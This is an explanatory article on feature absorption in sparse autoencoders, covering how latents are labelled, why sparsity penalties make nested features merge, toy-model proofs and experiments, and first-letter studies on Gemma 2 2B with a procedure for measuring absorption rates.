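# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders and the gaps it leaves in feature labels

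## How sparse autoencoder latents get their labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. These parts are called latents, and an SAE may have thousands or millions of them. A second language model reads the texts that activate a latent and writes a short label for it, such as "words starting with S". Researchers use the labels to look for concepts inside the model, trace how it reaches an answer, or monitor it for worrying behaviour. In feature absorption, a latent fails to activate on some inputs that its label covers because a more specific latent activates in its place.

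### Activations, features and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer produces an activation, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Reading the numbers one at a time gives little idea of what the model represents about the token. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

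Most work on SAEs starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that a model stores many concepts as directions in this space. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write an activation x as a sum:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one concept, each f (zero or larger) measures how strongly that concept is present, and b is a constant offset. For the token "short", the sum might contain a direction for "starts with S", another for adjectives and another for the word itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites some evidence for the conjecture that is older than today's language models and comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

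A feature is a concept that the model represents in its activations, but the term is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues first considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Limiting features to properties that humans understand would exclude any that a model has discovered but people have not. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

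A neuron is a single unit of the network. In language models, the term usually means a hidden unit in one of the MLP blocks, which sit between the attention layers. Neurons were the obvious things to label, but early attempts went badly. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the figures for language models looked poor in 2023. In one small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, and an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

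Superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, became the prevailing explanation. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, since one feature's presence looks like the faint presence of its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together and the network can filter out much of the noise. If real models do the same, each neuron takes part in many features, and an accurate label for it would be a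 list of unrelated things.

That view of neurons is now disputed. In October 2026 Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report one dominant role for most neurons of another Qwen model, while allowing that some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAEs. By contrast, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and found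 that the number of neurons a model needs per token rises with its size, about twentyfold between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3. The dispute affects whether anyone should train an SAE, but leaves open how far to trust the labels on the many SAEs that already exist.

### From activation to latent

If activations are sums of directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE does this without supervision: as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses, training requires only unlabelled activations, so nobody tells the network which concepts to find. It consists of two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

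z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + c

The input is the activation x, z holds one number for each latent, and x̂ is the approximate reconstruction of x. E and D are weight matrices, e and c are constant offsets, and σ is a nonlinearity that sets low values to zero.

Each latent has an encoder direction, which is its row of E, and a decoder direction, which is its column of D. To determine whether the latent fires, the SAE multiplies x by the encoder direction entry by entry, sums the products, adds the latent's offset and applies σ. In the simplest design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The latent fires if the output of σ is above zero. It then adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction, scaled by how strongly it fired. The two directions need not point the same way.

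The number of latents in an SAE, called its width, is much larger than the number of dimensions in x. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4. Very few latents are active on any one input, and the average number is called the L0. In the SAEs used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), fewer than 60 latents contributed to any reconstruction.

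Training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible. In its general form the loss has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is a sparsity penalty S, which grows as more latents fire or as they fire more strongly, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given width and training method, it is typically impossible to make the code sparser without reconstructing the activations less accurately.

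Designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- An L1 penalty sets S to the sum of all the latents' activations, which is convenient for training but also shrinks the activations of the latents that do fire.
- TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input, so that the designer fixes the L0 in advance.
- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, gives each latent its own threshold, sets everything below it to zero, leaves everything above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

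Bolik and colleagues point out that under TopK, each newly active latent makes another inactive. Whether a latent is inactive can therefore depend on competing latents as well as on the input.

The training loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and neither term refers to concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat the recovery of any particular structure as a separate matter from both. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but nobody would learn anything about the model from it.

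The distinction between "feature" and "latent" is therefore useful. Bolik and colleagues use "feature" for a concept that the model itself operates on, and "latent" for a direction that the SAE has learned, which may or may not encode such a feature. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) likewise describes a latent as an encoder-decoder pair that belongs to the SAE, as opposed to a feature of the data. Much of the literature uses the terms more loosely. Paulo and colleagues call the SAE's hidden units features, and *Position* (2025) uses "feature" for the number that a unit computes and "concept" for the property in the text. The loose usage makes it easy to assume that an SAE with a latent for "starts with S" has captured the model's feature for "starts with S", an assumption that needs to be checked.

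### Writing the label

A newly trained latent has no label, only a row of weights, a column of weights and an index number. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, record where the latent fires, and ask a language model what the passages with the strongest activations have in common.

Paulo and colleagues, for example, built a labelling pipeline that began by recording latent activations over a sample of 10 million tokens of web text. For each latent, they took 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, each containing at least one token on which the latent fired. They marked the activating tokens, listed the strength of each activation after the excerpt, then gave the whole set to Llama 3.1 70B and asked for a description. In one of their examples, the excerpts include "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the label begins "Prepositions and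 verbs denoting directional movement or change". They estimated that labelling a million latents this way would cost about $200.

A latent's label depends on which excerpts the explaining model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that when the model was given only the strongest activations, its labels were often concise and specific but failed to describe the latent's weaker activations. Sampling evenly from every strength band sometimes produced labels too broad to be informative. Sampling at random from a wider set of activating excerpts produced labels that covered more of the latent's range but occasionally described its strongest activations less well.

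Some latents provide few or no activating examples on which to base a label. In a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 latents, an average of 15% per layer never fired in the 10 million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. Other latents are hard to describe by the inputs that activate them. One latent made the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple property in common.

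A label also depends on the labeler and the method. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents, lists two machine-written labels for the same latent of Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced "Simultaneously or time". OpenAI's o4-mini, with a different prompting method, described the latent as firing on the idiom "kill two birds with one stone". A label is a hypothesis about the inputs on which a latent fires, and Lamsiyah and colleagues rate the evidence for a label as weak when it consists only of selected activating examples.

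### The labelled latent as a classifier

Once a latent has a label, people tend to use it as a classifier for that label. For example, they assume that a latent labeled "words starting with S" fires exactly when the token starts with S. But a latent can fire where its label does not apply, or fail to fire where it does.

Suppose that someone runs 1,000 words through a model, 100 of which start with S, and notes when this latent fires. The counts here are invented:

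| | Starts with S | Does not start with S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Latent silent | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is how often the label fits the input when the latent fires, which here is 80 out of 80 times, or 100%. Recall is how often the latent fires when the label fits the input, which is 80 out of 100 times, or 80%. Many papers combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is about 0.89 here.

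The labelling model received excerpts only from the top row of the table, because an excerpt qualifies only if the latent fires on it. All of the words in those excerpts start with S, so the label looks flawless. Adding more excerpts would not change this, since even the full set of 80 contains none of the 20 words that the latent missed. Activating examples can reveal imperfect precision, at least at the activation strengths sampled, but they can't show how many matching inputs the latent misses, which is needed to measure recall. Filling in the bottom row requires collecting inputs that fit the label, regardless of whether the latent fires on them.

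Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), who named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*, observe that most work on interpreting SAEs mainly studies the examples with the highest activations, and that several of the more rigorous studies measured only precision.

Some authors apply precision and recall to the label instead of the latent. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", with the explanation that it responds to every "stop". They describe overly broad explanations like this as having good recall and poor precision, because the explanation predicts all of the real activations and many that never happen. Judged as a detector of the word "stop", the same unit has perfect precision and poor recall. This second usage, which treats the latent as the classifier and the label as the standard, reveals cases where a latent stays silent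 even though its label applies.

Measuring recall requires an independent way to tell whether a concept is present. For first letters, a word list is enough. To test whether the model's activations also contain the information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier (typically logistic regression) that learns from activations paired with known answers. The probe's weights give a direction for the concept, and its accuracy shows how well a linear classifier can recover the concept from the activations.

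A k-sparse probe uses only k neurons or latents, which the researcher selects beforehand as the most informative about the concept. With k = 1, the probe tests how well a single latent represents the concept. If the probe performs clearly better with k = 2, the second latent adds information that the first lacks.

To ablate a latent, researchers set it to zero while the model runs and measure how the output changes. Chanin and colleagues, for instance, track how strongly the model favours the correct first letter over the other 25. A large drop is evidence that the answer depended on what that latent contributed, regardless of its label.

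## What feature absorption is and why sparsity produces it

Many concepts in text are nested. Every labrador is a dog, and every occurrence of the word "short" is a word that starts with S. Chanin and colleagues define feature f₁ as the parent and feature f₂ as the child if f₁ is present whenever f₂ is. The reverse does not hold, because most words that start with S are not "short".

Feature absorption is one way an SAE can encode a nested pair of features. The child's latent includes the parent's direction as well as the child's, and the parent's latent does not activate when the child is present. On other inputs, the parent's latent activates as its label describes.

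### Two ways to encode "short"

Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two directions, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. The SAE has to rebuild that sum from its latents.

Most people would expect the autoencoder to use two latents. One would fire on every word that starts with S and add the "starts with S" direction, while the other would fire on "short" and add the "short" direction. Both labels would then be accurate, but "short" would activate two latents.

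A single latent can reconstruct the whole activation for "short" if its decoder direction is the sum of the "short" and "starts with S" directions. This latent still fires only on "short". The "starts with S" latent must then stay off for this word, or the "starts with S" direction would be added twice. That latent's decoder direction is still "starts with S", but its encoder now detects words that start with S, except "short".

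Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, so they differ only in the sparsity term, which is lower for the solution with a single active latent. Chanin and colleagues found a pair of latents that behaves this way on the word "short" in an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B. This arrangement is possible because a latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ, so one proposed remedy is to tie them together.

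Absorption affects the labels of both latents. Someone who labelled them from activating texts would probably write "words starting with S" and "the word 'short'". The first label would cover "short", a word on which its latent never fires. The second would correctly describe when its latent fires, but would leave out part of what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

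Chanin and colleagues turn this comparison into a proof. They call the parent's direction f₁ and the child's f₂, and assume that the two are perpendicular and have length 1. A present feature contributes its direction at a strength of exactly 1. The latents use ReLU with no offsets, and the sparsity penalty is L1. Every other feature has its own latent and a direction perpendicular to these two, so it drops out of the calculation.

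A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the child's latent absorbs:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child's latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

At δ = 0 each latent handles its own feature and nothing else. At δ = 1 absorption is complete.

To find a latent's activation, multiply the input by the encoder direction. The product of two perpendicular vectors is zero, and the product of a length-1 vector with itself is one. When only the parent is present, the input is f₁. The parent's latent fires at (f₁ − δf₂)·f₁ = 1, the child's latent stays at f₂·f₁ = 0, and the reconstruction is f₁, as it should be. When both features are present, the input is f₁ + f₂ and the activations are:

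parent's latent: (f₁ − δf₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ

child's latent: f₂·(f₁ + f₂) = 1

Multiplying each activation by its decoder direction gives the reconstruction:

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The δ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1. When neither feature is present, both latents are zero. An error would occur only if the child appeared without its parent, which the definition of a nested pair rules out.

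Now let p₁₁ be the probability that both features are present, and p₁₀ the probability that the parent is present alone. The activations add up to 2 − δ when both are present and to 1 when the parent is alone. The average sparsity cost is therefore:

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Raising δ lowers the sparsity penalty at a constant rate of p₁₁. The reconstruction error stays at zero, so the total loss is lowest at δ = 1 for any positive λ.

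Suppose that the child is present on 5% of inputs and that the parent appears without it on another 20%. With p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, the cost falls from 0.30 to 0.25:

| δ | Parent's latent when both are present | L1 cost | Average number of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last two columns show that the L1 penalty falls with every small increase in δ, so gradient descent has a slope to follow from the start. The number of active latents stays the same until δ reaches 1, because a latent that fires at 0.1 counts as much as one that fires at full strength. A penalty on the count alone therefore doesn't fall until absorption is complete.

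A fixed limit on the number of active latents can also make the loss fall as absorption increases. Suppose a TopK SAE has room for only one latent on an input that contains both features. It keeps the child's latent, which fires at 1, and discards the parent's, which fires at 1 − δ. The reconstruction is then f₂ + δf₁, with a squared error of (1 − δ)². This error falls as δ rises towards 1, so here the reconstruction term itself favours absorption.

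The proof overstates how much absorption reduces the L1 penalty, because it lets the child's decoder direction, f₂ + δf₁, grow longer as δ increases, and a longer decoder direction allows a smaller activation. Without some constraint, an SAE could reduce any L1 penalty by lengthening its decoder directions and shrinking its activations. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, follows earlier work in preventing this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. The child's latent then has to fire at √(1 + δ²) when both features are present, and the penalty becomes p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀. It still falls over the whole range of δ, but only from 0.30 to about 0.27, which is a little over half of the reduction without the constraint.

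### Absorption in toy models

The proof shows which of these solutions has the lowest loss, but not whether training reaches it. Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They gave four features perpendicular directions in a space of 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each, always at a strength of 1. They then trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations.

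When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Each feature got its own latent, whose encoder and decoder directions matched the feature's direction.

The researchers then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was present, but kept its overall rate at 5%, which gives the probabilities in the table above. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction, but its encoder gained a negative component along feature 1, and the latent fired only when feature 0 was present without feature 1. The other latent's decoder direction became a mixture of both features. Features 2 and 3, which remained independent, were recovered as cleanly as before.

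The comparison is convincing because little changed between the two runs. There were as many latents as features, so a shortage of latents cannot explain the result, and the feature directions were perpendicular, which rules out interference. As a detector for feature 0, the parent's latent would have a precision of 100%, since it never fires without that feature. Its recall would be 80%, since feature 1 is also present a fifth of the times feature 0 appears, and the latent does not fire then.

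Features in a real model are unlikely to have the same strength every time. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent vary slightly, the result was partial absorption, in which the parent's latent still fires alongside the child's but only weakly. Their sample activations were as follows:

| Parent's true strength | Child's true strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
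| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

A latent that carries two directions adds them in a fixed ratio, so it can't adjust when one feature is stronger than usual. The parent's latent makes up the difference, adding 0.22 in the second row to reach a total of 1.00 and 0.12 in the third row to reach 0.90. The child's latent must therefore supply about 0.78 of the parent's direction in both cases. When the parent's true strength is only 0.75, the child's latent already supplies enough of that direction, so the parent's latent does not activate.

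Partial absorption lowers the L1 penalty without reducing the number of active latents. In the second row, the activations sum to 1.49, compared with 2 for two separate latents. Partial absorption also makes recall depend on the threshold for counting a latent as firing. The second row is a hit if any activation above zero counts, but a miss if the latent must reach at least half its usual strength.

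Absorption can also occur when the child feature sometimes appears without the parent. In another run, the child appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone, but at 0.67 when both were present. Chanin and colleagues describe the pattern as weaker than in their other examples, and the parent's latent did not drop to zero in the samples they give.

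The algebra of the proof suggests why exceptions weaken absorption. When the child appears alone, with probability p₀₁, its latent wrongly adds δf₁, which causes a squared error of δ². The part of the loss that depends on δ becomes:

p₀₁δ² − λp₁₁δ

This is lowest at δ = λp₁₁/(2p₀₁), or at δ = 1 if that value is larger than 1. Any positive penalty therefore makes some absorption optimal, and the optimal amount increases with the penalty and decreases as the child appears alone more often.

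The last of these toy runs used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs rather than the number on each one. BatchTopK has no L1 term. Chanin and colleagues used 12 perpendicular features and an average of two active latents per input. The parent was present in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of the inputs that contained the parent, and each of the other ten features in 15% of inputs. The latents for the parent and child again showed a clear absorption pattern.

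These rates suggest how the limit on latents had the same effect as the penalty. An average input contains 2.14 features, slightly more than the two latents allowed. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the average input needs only 1.90 latents, which is within the limit. The run is good evidence that absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. However, giving each feature its own latent would have exceeded the limit, so the run does not show what would happen with a higher one.

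### How far the argument extends

Chanin and colleagues note that their conclusion assumes an SAE whose encoder and decoder take the forms in the proof. They compare only the solutions along one line, from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so a better solution might lie elsewhere. They also assume that features are perpendicular, while superposition implies that real features overlap.

Overlap between the two directions makes little difference for a single pair of features. Let c be the cosine similarity of the directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. With decoder directions of length 1, representing both features separately gives an L1 penalty of 2. Using one latent that points along their sum gives a penalty of √(2 + 2c), which is less than 2 unless the directions are identical. The encoder can still switch the parent's latent off when both features are present. A real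 SAE has to do this despite interference from thousands of other features, which this calculation does not cover.

Dorrell removes the restriction to one line of solutions and derives a condition that the latents must meet at any minimum of the L1 loss, without assuming anything about how the data arose. The condition concerns how one latent varies while another is off. Since every labrador is a dog, a "labrador" latent is always off when a "dog" latent is off. It doesn't vary there, so the condition fails unless the two directions are perfectly aligned. An optimal SAE therefore cannot contain both latents in their pure form. Absorption avoids this by turning "dog" into "dog but not labrador", so that the two latents never fire together.

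Dorrell also tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, which form about 14 million pairs, he found no violations on the kind of text used in training. He did find violations when he ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia or on code, and they tended to involve nested latents. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired whenever a latent for "as/like" did.

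These results fit the theory but are weaker evidence for absorption than they may seem. A pair passes if the child's latent fires alone on even a few inputs, so the absence of violations does not show that any particular pair is absorbed. Dorrell also points out that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They apply to an ideal encoder that finds the best activations for every input, which the single encoder layer of an ordinary SAE may not do.

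Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain absorption through partial minima, which are points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss, and where gradient descent can get stuck. In their example, one latent responds only to border collies and another to the three remaining breeds of dog. They prove that nested concepts make such arrangements possible and connect them to partial minima. Absorption could therefore persist even where a better solution exists, whereas in the proof by Chanin and colleagues absorption is the better solution. The analysis relies on an approximation for features so rare that they almost always occur one at a time, which does not fit well with parents and children, since these by definition occur together.

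Another theoretical paper uses the word "absorption" for something close to the opposite. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply it to a family of children, such as apple, banana and pear, that collapses into a single latent for "fruit". What gets lost in that case is the detail of the children. They prove that the collapse is cheaper than a separate latent for each child when

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

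where k is the number of children present at once and α is the strength of what distinguishes each child from the parent. With only one child present the threshold is infinite, so the collapse never pays. The child latents in their comparison already contain the parent's direction, much like the "short" latent after it has absorbed "starts with S". Zhang and colleagues themselves distinguish their notion from the gaps in firing that Chanin and colleagues measure, and their threshold should not be read as a prediction of those gaps.

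### How often clean absorption appears in a larger test

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (September 2026), Plascencia used a much larger set of artificial features and strict definitions of success and failure. The study followed a protocol from Lionel Levine's research agenda on superposition and aimed to map when an SAE recovers the true features and when it merges nested ones.

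The data contained 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs. A setting called the nesting fraction determined how many of these pairs were parent and child, from none to all. The protocol also varied the L1 penalty and the width of the SAE, which gave 165 combinations of settings with 20 training runs for each. It defined the outcomes as follows:

- **Recovery:** every feature has a latent of its own whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the feature's direction.
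- **Merge:** the decoder direction of an active latent is very nearly a positive mixture of two features, and its similarity to each of them is no more than 0.9.
- **Split:** at least two active latents each have a similarity of 0.95 or more with the same feature.

Full absorption would count as a merge. If the parent and child features are perpendicular, a latent that carries both in equal parts has a similarity of about 0.71 with each. Weaker absorption could fail to count, because a latent with less than about half as much of the parent's direction as of the child's still has a similarity above 0.9 with the child.

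Plascencia never observed clean absorption. He ran the exact protocol for ten of the 165 combinations, training 200 SAEs, and found no merges or full recoveries. He then trained 3,300 more SAEs to cover all the combinations, using the small random batches that are standard in practice, and again found neither. There were no merges even when every feature belonged to a nested pair.

Instead, he found a "diffuse phase", in which the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly but few latents resembled any true feature. Across the ten combinations, the typical feature's best match among the latents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The 200 SAEs matched 215 of the 51,200 features they could have matched. Doubling the training length for one combination changed almost nothing. Doubling the width helped more, raising the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6% in the one comparison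 under the exact protocol.

Conclusions from small examples may not carry over to trained SAEs. For two features, theory predicts the absorbed solution, with one latent for the parent and one for the combination of parent and child. Plascencia concludes that predictions about optimal SAEs need not describe the SAEs that training produces. He does not claim that training missed the minimum of its own loss, because the theory assumes an ideal encoder and his SAEs had an ordinary one.

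The result is much weaker evidence against absorption itself. Recovery failed even with a nesting fraction of zero, when there were no parent or child features and so absorption could not occur. An SAE can only show a clean gap in a "starts with S" latent if it has such a latent. These SAEs also weren't usefully sparse. At a width of 256, an average of roughly 75 to 120 latents were active, although an input contained about eight true features or fewer.

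The incentive to absorb was also small, because the saving in the proof is proportional to how often the child appears. A nested child appeared on one input in 1,024, compared with one in 20 in the four-feature experiment. Plascencia acknowledges that nesting a pair also makes its child 32 times rarer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity. The experiment also tests only the basic design with ReLU and an L1 penalty, and uses a single random draw of the feature directions.

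Other synthetic tests suggest that how well an SAE recovers features depends heavily on its design and the data. Tang and colleagues placed 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and counted how many had a latent with a similarity above 0.95. A plain ReLU SAE recovered none of them, while a TopK SAE recovered 85%. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and TopK came close to perfect recovery in one of two data settings. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered almost none of the features, although they explained about 70% of the variance in the activations.

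The largest of these tests, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), includes nesting on a more realistic scale, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, 10,880 of them in hierarchies. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best. The best of five SAE designs reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, while probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. SAEs can therefore learn recognisable latents for many features in nested data and still detect them less reliably than a probe. The benchmark also includes correlated features, superposition and SAEs with fewer latents than features. The paper does not count absorbed pairs, so it is unknown how much of the shortfall comes from absorption.

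## The first-letter experiments

In a toy model the experimenter chooses the features, so a latent that misses one is easy to spot. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model. To show that a "deception" latent has gaps, for example, researchers would first have to agree on which texts involve deception. But a few lines of code can list every token in a model's vocabulary that starts with S, so Chanin and colleagues could study first letters knowing the right answer for every token.

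A language model receives each token as a single unit, not as a sequence of letters. It can name the first letter of "short" only if it has learned that fact and represents it in its activations. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model and the main one in the experiments, has evidently learned first letters. Given ten solved examples, it names them accurately for both short and long tokens, though it spells whole words less accurately as they get longer. Words and first letters also form a hierarchy that should lead to absorption, since "short" always starts with S.

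### Prompts, probes and latents

The experiments used words that were single tokens made up of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt gave the model some solved examples and then a new word. One prompt contains "tartan has the first letter: T" and "mirth has the first letter: M", and ends with "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". Chanin and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the new word ("dog" in this example). They trained a logistic regression probe for each letter on 80% of the words and evaluated both the probes and the SAEs on the other 20%.

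The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. The researchers used all of its residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. These JumpReLU SAEs cover the model's 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25, at a range of L0 values.

The researchers found the "starts with S" latent in an SAE by comparing the probe's direction with every latent's encoder direction and taking the latent with the highest cosine similarity. Repeating this for each letter gave 26 first-letter latents per SAE. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, had a much higher similarity than the rest. Choosing the best latent with a k-sparse probe at k = 1 gave nearly identical results, so a poor choice of latent is unlikely to explain the results that follow.

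### How well single latents detect a letter

None of the SAEs had first-letter latents that matched the probe's average F1 score. The probe had an advantage, since it was trained on labelled words and the SAEs were not. But its success shows that the first-letter information was available to the SAEs.

In low-L0 SAEs, the first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall. They seldom fired on a word with the wrong first letter but missed many with the right one. In high-L0 SAEs, they fired on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones. The low-L0 latents would therefore look best to someone who labels latents from activating examples, because nearly all of those examples would fit the label.

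F1 scores, which balance the two errors, peaked between these extremes. The best values of L0 were about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because they are based on averages and the best L0 differs between letters. Scores for rare letters such as Z were highest at the lowest L0, while scores for other letters peaked at around 30 to 50.

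The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by editing the latents. They set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero, then set the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its average activation on words that start with that letter. If these two latents carried all the relevant information, the model should name the new letter. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the edit had a substantial effect on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. It worked better in the narrower SAEs, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. The failures would make sense if other latents encoded the first letters of those words, but the researchers did not look for such latents in this experiment.

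### Latents 6510 and 1085

Latent 6510 in the layer 3 Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, which is only possible if precision and recall are both at least 0.68, so the latent could still miss up to about a third of the words that start with S.

One of the words latent 6510 misses is "short". When Chanin and colleagues ran a prompt containing several words that start with S, the latent fired on all the others. The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the model handles the word correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

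The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on the words it detects. If the decoder direction has length 1, a latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by this similarity. On "short", latent 1085 therefore adds about as much "starts with S" to the reconstruction as latent 6510 adds on the words it detects.

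An ablation experiment tested whether the model uses that contribution. The researchers measured the model's preference for the right letter by its logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

m = (logit of the correct letter) − (average logit of the other 25 letters)

They inserted the SAE into the model and added its reconstruction error back to its output, so the model behaved as it would without the SAE. Any change in m therefore came from the latent they set to zero.

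Ablating latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a drop of 6 divides the odds of the right letter against a typical wrong one by about 400. The information that "short" starts with S passed almost entirely through a latent that seems to concern only the word "short".

It was still possible that latent 1085 carried something else about the word from which later layers work out the spelling, and that its overlap with the probe was a coincidence. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the component along the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation. The latent no longer had a significant effect on the spelling, even though the removed component, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, accounts for only about 1.4% of the squared length of the decoder direction (0.12² ≈ 0.014).

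For this word in this SAE, the two experiments rule out the explanation that latent 6510 fails to activate because the model represents "short" differently from other S words. The "starts with S" direction is present in the activation for "short" and the model uses it, but the SAE has assigned it to another latent.

### Measuring the absorption rate

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues turned the analysis of "short" into a procedure that they could run on every letter and every SAE:

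1. Find the main latents for the letter. Start with the best single latent according to a k-sparse probe, and add the next one if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step allows for cases in which an SAE has separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L.
2. Collect the test words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, use a random sample of 200.
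3. For each of these words, estimate how much ablating each active latent would change m.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

Rerunning the model for every latent in step 3 would take a long time, so the researchers used integrated gradients instead. This method estimates each latent's effect from the slope of m at several points between a baseline and the latent's actual activation.

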